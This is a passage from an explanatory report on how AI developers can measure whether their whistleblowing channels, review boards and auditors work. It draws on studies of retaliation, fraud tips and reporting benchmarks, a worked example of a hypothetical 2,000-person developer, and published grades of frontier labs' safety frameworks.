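| Robodebt, 2014–2019 | Officials in one department, then a minister | Wrong recipient at first; later, lawyers who lacked independence | No launch until an independent lawyer has given an opinion that every department involved receives |
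| Copilot Designer, 2023–2024 | A shared email address, product managers, lawyers and finally the directors | A route that did not reach the product team | Case numbers, deadlines and automatic referral to the team that can fix the fault |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2025 | Safety staff and, allegedly, top executives | A threshold set too high or, if the lawsuit is right, no power to challenge the executives | An outside specialist in violent threats who can refer a case to the police, and a check for new accounts after a ban |

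## Measuring whether the mechanisms work

Measuring how often organisations act on warnings requires records of both the warnings they heeded and those they ignored, and companies seldom release either. Researchers have instead studied what is easier to observe, such as famous whistleblowers, detected frauds, court cases and the customers of firms that sell reporting software.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

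Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on most cases, using interviews and press reports to record 58 details about the person, the wrongdoing and what happened afterwards. At least 17 of the 30 people faced retaliation, and three more cases were unclear (57–67%). Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Whistleblowing damaged 43–57% of careers and helped 17–30%. Only four people (13%) sought anonymity.

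Beri and Baker admit that their sample is small, biased towards famous cases and limited to people whose reports had some effect. Anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous, so 13% is probably far too low an estimate of the share of all whistleblowers who are anonymous. In a benchmark by Safecall (2026), a company that runs reporting lines, 56% of reports were anonymous.

The retaliation figure is probably too high for an ordinary user of a reporting channel, because dismissals make stories more newsworthy and an engineer whose manager thanks her and fixes the fault will not appear on Wikipedia. Even if the 30 whistleblowers had been a random sample, 17 cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%. The study is good evidence that retaliation can be severe, but it can't be used to estimate an AI tester's risk of retaliation.

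### Frauds and lawsuits

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly collects cases of fraud that people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries, with a median loss of $104,000. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026), and 55% of the tips came from employees. Employees' tips therefore exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* adds that tips were almost three times as likely to uncover a fraud as internal audit, the next most common method.

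The survey includes only frauds that somebody found, so it does not measure how many employees noticed a fraud and kept quiet. Employers also want to hear about fraud because they lose money from it. A developer may profit from releasing a dangerous model while other people bear the risk, so its managers have less reason to welcome a tip. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, which would be much too slow for a model due for release in ten days.

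Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US listed companies, using data from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) is the researchers' own summary of an earlier version of the paper. An increase of one standard deviation in use of the system (roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses it more than five in six companies do) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. The study found no sign that heavier use led to more reports to regulators.

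If more reports simply meant more wrongdoing, these companies should have faced more lawsuits. The study is therefore a good reason not to be alarmed when reports increase, but it is weaker evidence that reporting prevents lawsuits. Companies with active systems were also more profitable, and companies with weak corporate governance were less likely to use their systems actively. A well-run company may both advertise its hotline and give people fewer reasons to sue. Stubben and Welch adjusted for differences between companies but could not adjust for everything that makes a company well run.

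Most of the reports were also unlike an AI safety warning. Nearly 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8.1% workplace safety and 0.7% accounting.

### The claim about 90% of retaliation cases

AIWI warns AI staff that more than nine in ten retaliation cases involve people who reported internally. That figure comes from a working paper by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and legal staff at his firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which publicised it in *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024).

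For *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, Kohn, Petit and colleagues read published decisions from 2010 to 2018 under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts. They found 102 in which the record made clear whom the employee had told. In 91% of these, the alleged retaliation followed a purely internal report. Another 5% involved only a report to the government, and 4% involved both. Nineteen cases included a ruling that illegal retaliation had occurred, and 18 of those employees had reported only internally.

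This does not mean that 91% of internal reporters suffer retaliation, because Kohn and colleagues did not count the people who reported without trouble.

They nevertheless conclude that internal reporters face "higher rates of retaliation" than people who go to the government. Whether that is true depends on how many employees choose each route. Posner's *Are Most Whistleblowers Just Rogue Employees Out For a Buck?* describes a poll of 4,600 employees in which only 2% reported misconduct externally. If 2% of reporters went outside their organisation, they would account for 9% of the retaliation cases, and an external reporter would be nearly five times as likely as an internal one to end up in such a case.

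This calculation is no more reliable than the original claim, because the poll covered all kinds of misconduct, and people who go to the government may have more serious cases and better lawyers. But it shows that the same court decisions can support opposite conclusions, depending on a number that nobody has measured for these companies.

The order of events also affects how cases are counted. The National Whistleblower Center, whose board Kohn chairs, studied employees who sued under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Orr reports that 89.7% of them had first raised the matter internally. If most people report internally first, many employers will retaliate before the employee has had time to go anywhere else, and the case will count as internal. The court decisions show that reporting internally doesn't guarantee safety, but not that the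 same employee would have been safer going to a regulator.

### What a developer of 2,000 people should count

A company can answer some of these questions about itself because it knows how many people reported and what happened to them, but many don't try. Australia's company regulator, ASIC (2025), surveyed 134 companies and found that 61% tracked the number of reports, 37% tracked how long cases took, and 34% tracked how many they substantiated. AIWI noted in its assessment that OpenAI's published policy has no performance indicators for its whistleblower channel.

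The table shows one year at an invented AI developer with 2,000 staff. The outside figures come from ASIC, Safecall and the NAVEX *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, which covers 4,052 organisations.

| Figure | Calculation | Result | Outside figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 30 reports ÷ 2,000 staff × 100 | 1.5 | Median of 1.65 (NAVEX) or 0.22 (ASIC) |
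| Anonymous share | 18 of 30 reports | 60% | 56% (Safecall) |
| Time to close | Median of 25 closed cases | 34 days | Median of 28 days (NAVEX); average of 49 (ASIC) |
| Substantiation rate | 10 of 25 closed cases | 40% | Median of 44% (NAVEX); average of 24% (ASIC) |
| Reporters who left within two years | 5 of 24 named reporters from earlier years | 21% | None; 12% of similar colleagues left |
| Board refusals | 1 of 15 projects, with 2 more delayed | 7% | None |
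| Board conditions met on time | 12 of the 18 that fell due | 67% | None |

The first row looks normal, but the outside figures are a poor guide. At NAVEX's median rate, a company of this size would receive 33 reports a year, or 47 at the median rate for organisations that also record conversations with managers, emails and letters. Going by ASIC's median for companies with 1,000 to 2,499 staff and a reporting web page, it would receive only four. One reason for the gap is that NAVEX leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports, so a company of 2,000 people that received four would not appear in its data. The developer will learn more by counting reports the same way every year and comparing the results with those from its own earlier years.

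The company should also separate AI safety concerns from everything else. Suppose that only 4 of the 30 reports were about AI safety, that they took 20, 45, 71 and 90 days to close, and that the company released the model before the reviewers had finished the last two. The overall median of 34 days would not show this. For safety concerns, the company should therefore also track how many it resolved before the release or other irreversible step, which here is two out of four.

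A target for closing cases quickly can do harm, because investigators may well stop looking too early in order to meet it. In ASIC's survey, companies that averaged less than three weeks per case substantiated 15% of their cases, while slower companies substantiated between 26% and 33%. This is weak evidence, since only four companies were in the fastest group.

A substantiation rate near zero suggests that investigators are not investigating thoroughly or that staff misunderstand the channel. A rate near 100% is also worrying because it may mean that people report only what they can already prove. The rate may also depend on who investigates. ASIC found that it averaged 39% at companies where the legal team investigated, 29% where a dedicated whistleblowing team did, and 26% where human resources did. These figures do not fit the suspicion that lawyers bury reports, although lawyers may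 simply receive the strongest cases. Lawyers still have a conflict of interest if the reporter later sues.

Many safety concerns are disagreements about risk, which an investigator cannot confirm or reject the way they could an allegation of expense fraud. For these concerns, the company should record whether the right people saw the evidence and whether anything changed as a result.

Reporters left at almost twice the rate of similar colleagues, but this could be chance. If each of the 24 reporters had the same 12% chance of leaving as similar colleagues, five or more would still leave about 15% of the time. The company should read the files of the five who left and interview them before drawing a conclusion. It should also look at reporters' pay and promotions, because some people stay but stop advancing. It can track only reporters whose names it knows.

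A single refusal in 15 reviews is also hard to interpret. A board that rarely refuses might be a rubber stamp, or it might improve projects before they reach a vote. Stanford's panel, which eventually supported all 41 proposals, aimed to improve them. A board can find out which it is doing by keeping the plans from before and after each review and comparing them. It should also compare the list of launches with the list of reviews to find projects that nobody submitted.

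The conditions are easier to act on. Suppose that, of the six conditions teams did not meet on time, three were met late and three remain unmet on products that customers already use. The board's chair can immediately ask why those three are still unmet.

### Few reports: health or fear

Many executive teams told researchers that their goal was to have no reports, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*. A company can easily achieve this by keeping its channel obscure or making staff afraid to use it. In ASIC's survey, 30 of the 134 companies had received no reports in a year, including six with more than 2,500 staff. At some of these companies, managers may have solved problems early. At others, staff may not have known about the channel or trusted it, or the company may have failed to record reports.

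The developer can start by checking whether a group that filed no reports is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose that none of the 30 reports came from its research division, which has 400 people. At the company's average rate the division would have filed six, and the chance of it filing none by luck is about 1 in 400, so the lack of reports needs another explanation. A team of 40 would have filed 0.6 reports on average and would file none in more than half of all years, so a year without reports from that team needs no special explanation.

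An anonymous survey can help find the explanation. It should ask whether people have seen anything in the past year that could seriously harm someone or that broke the safety framework. If they have, it should ask whom they told and what happened next, or why they told nobody. The whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample often had to overcome fear of retaliation, social pressure or doubt that anyone would act, so the survey should offer all three as answers to that last question.

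Suppose that 320 of the 400 researchers reply and 48 have seen such a problem. If 44 of them told a manager and got a satisfactory answer, the division probably handles its problems well and rarely needs the channel. If 26 told nobody, mostly because they feared for their jobs, the lack of reports is a bad sign. The survey could understate this fear, since some of the 80 who did not reply may have been too frightened to trust it. An outside firm should run the survey and withhold results for very small groups.

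Surveys of this kind across several AI developers would be valuable because AIWI's survey and interviews cannot show how common such problems are. In ASIC's sample, 58% of companies had not asked their employees in the past year about the programme or the wider culture of speaking up.

Some checks do not depend on people's willingness to answer questions. The company can check, for each of its last ten serious incidents, whether anyone knew of the danger beforehand and, if so, reported it. If staff knew in seven cases and reported in one, the channel is failing, even if it receives few complaints. The company can also ask 20 randomly chosen employees to find the reporting form. If half of them can't, a low number of reports may have more to do with not knowing how to report than with fear.

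A change in the share of reports made anonymously can also be a sign of how much people trust the company. ASIC found a median of 0.75 reports per 100 employees at companies where at most a quarter of reports were anonymous, compared with 0.49 where more than three-quarters were. People who trust the company may be more willing both to report and to give their names. But the anonymous share can also rise because the company has introduced a better web form, so it isn't enough on its own to judge trust.

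Organisations should count retaliation claims separately from other reports. In NAVEX's data, investigators substantiated 16% of retaliation claims, compared with a median of 44% for reports overall. Retaliation is hard to prove, which may explain the gap, but investigators may also be too ready to believe managers. A second investigator from outside the company could re-examine a few rejected claims each year.

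If fear or ignorance is the problem, the developer will want to know whether its remedy works. Among Australian companies with 5,000 or more staff, those that trained people repeatedly had a median of 0.45 reports per 100 employees, against 0.05 for those that gave no training, but companies that train their staff probably differ in other ways too. The developer could run a fairer test by training a randomly chosen half of its teams first and surveying both halves three months later. It should compare how many people know about and trust the channel, because with about 15 reports a year from each half, even a large difference in the number of reports could be due to chance.

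### Internal auditors and directors

The people who run a channel or a board should not be the only ones to judge it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a permanent team, independent of senior management and reporting to the directors, that checks whether the company's risk management works. The team could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework or only appears to.

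In the hypothetical case of the omitted test, an internal auditor could have checked the logs of the twelve required tests against the release report and noticed that one was missing. To assess the reporting channel, an auditor could pick 20 case files at random and check the dates, the investigators' conflicts of interest and the reasons for closing each case. With the directors' permission, the auditor could also submit a harmless test report to see who answers it and how quickly.

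Schuett suggests that internal audit could also receive reports from whistleblowers. This would give staff a contact outside the management hierarchy, but the auditors could not credibly assess their own handling of those reports. A company that uses internal audit this way should have someone else assess how the reports are handled.

He also acknowledges that internal audit slows decisions down, that senior managers may find informal ways to influence it, and that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. When he wrote the article, none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit team. The directors can reduce the risk of capture by appointing the team's head and setting its budget themselves. They should also read a few complete case files each year, because a table of averages would not have shown them the two models released before their safety reviews ended.

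### Outside auditors under the White House accord

Outside auditors are further from management, and six large companies have promised to use them. The White House accord of September 2026 includes four commitments, one of which is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The commitments are voluntary, although Koch and two co-authors recall that President Trump called them "morally binding". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

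The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired to test models may have little experience investigating how a company treats its staff. The standards should require auditors to examine review boards and reporting channels, choose for themselves which files to read, and interview employees without a manager present.

Koch and his co-authors object that a company under a voluntary system shares only what it wants. They point out that OpenAI did not disclose at least one incident involving its AI agents for weeks, until outside investigators found it. An auditor who relied on the company's list of incidents could have missed it. Auditors also depend on the companies that pay them. The directors should therefore hire them, not the executives, and the contract should let them publish a summary that management cannot edit.

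### Grades for safety frameworks

Outsiders without access to a company can still grade what it publishes. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who oversees the process. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

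Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best promise its rivals had made on every criterion would score 54%. The gap was widest for oversight, where matching the best promises would give a score of 75% but the median company scored 20%. Most developers could therefore promise much more by adopting commitments that other companies have already made.

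These grades are based on published documents, so Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with good but unpublished practices will score too low, and that one with detailed promises it doesn't keep will score too high. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, despite a commitment to share its test results. Public grades may even encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation.

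The grades also depend more on whether a safeguard exists than on how good it is. A company can earn credit for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor with too little expertise. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, even though that executive had a conflict of interest over complaints about the framework.

Graders can also disagree because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another project, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20% for their safety practices more broadly. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. Grades also go out of date. The team assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

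A developer's promise is useful evidence when someone can check it against records. If the developer promises to acknowledge every report within two working days, an auditor can sample 20 case files and count how many reports it acknowledged on time.
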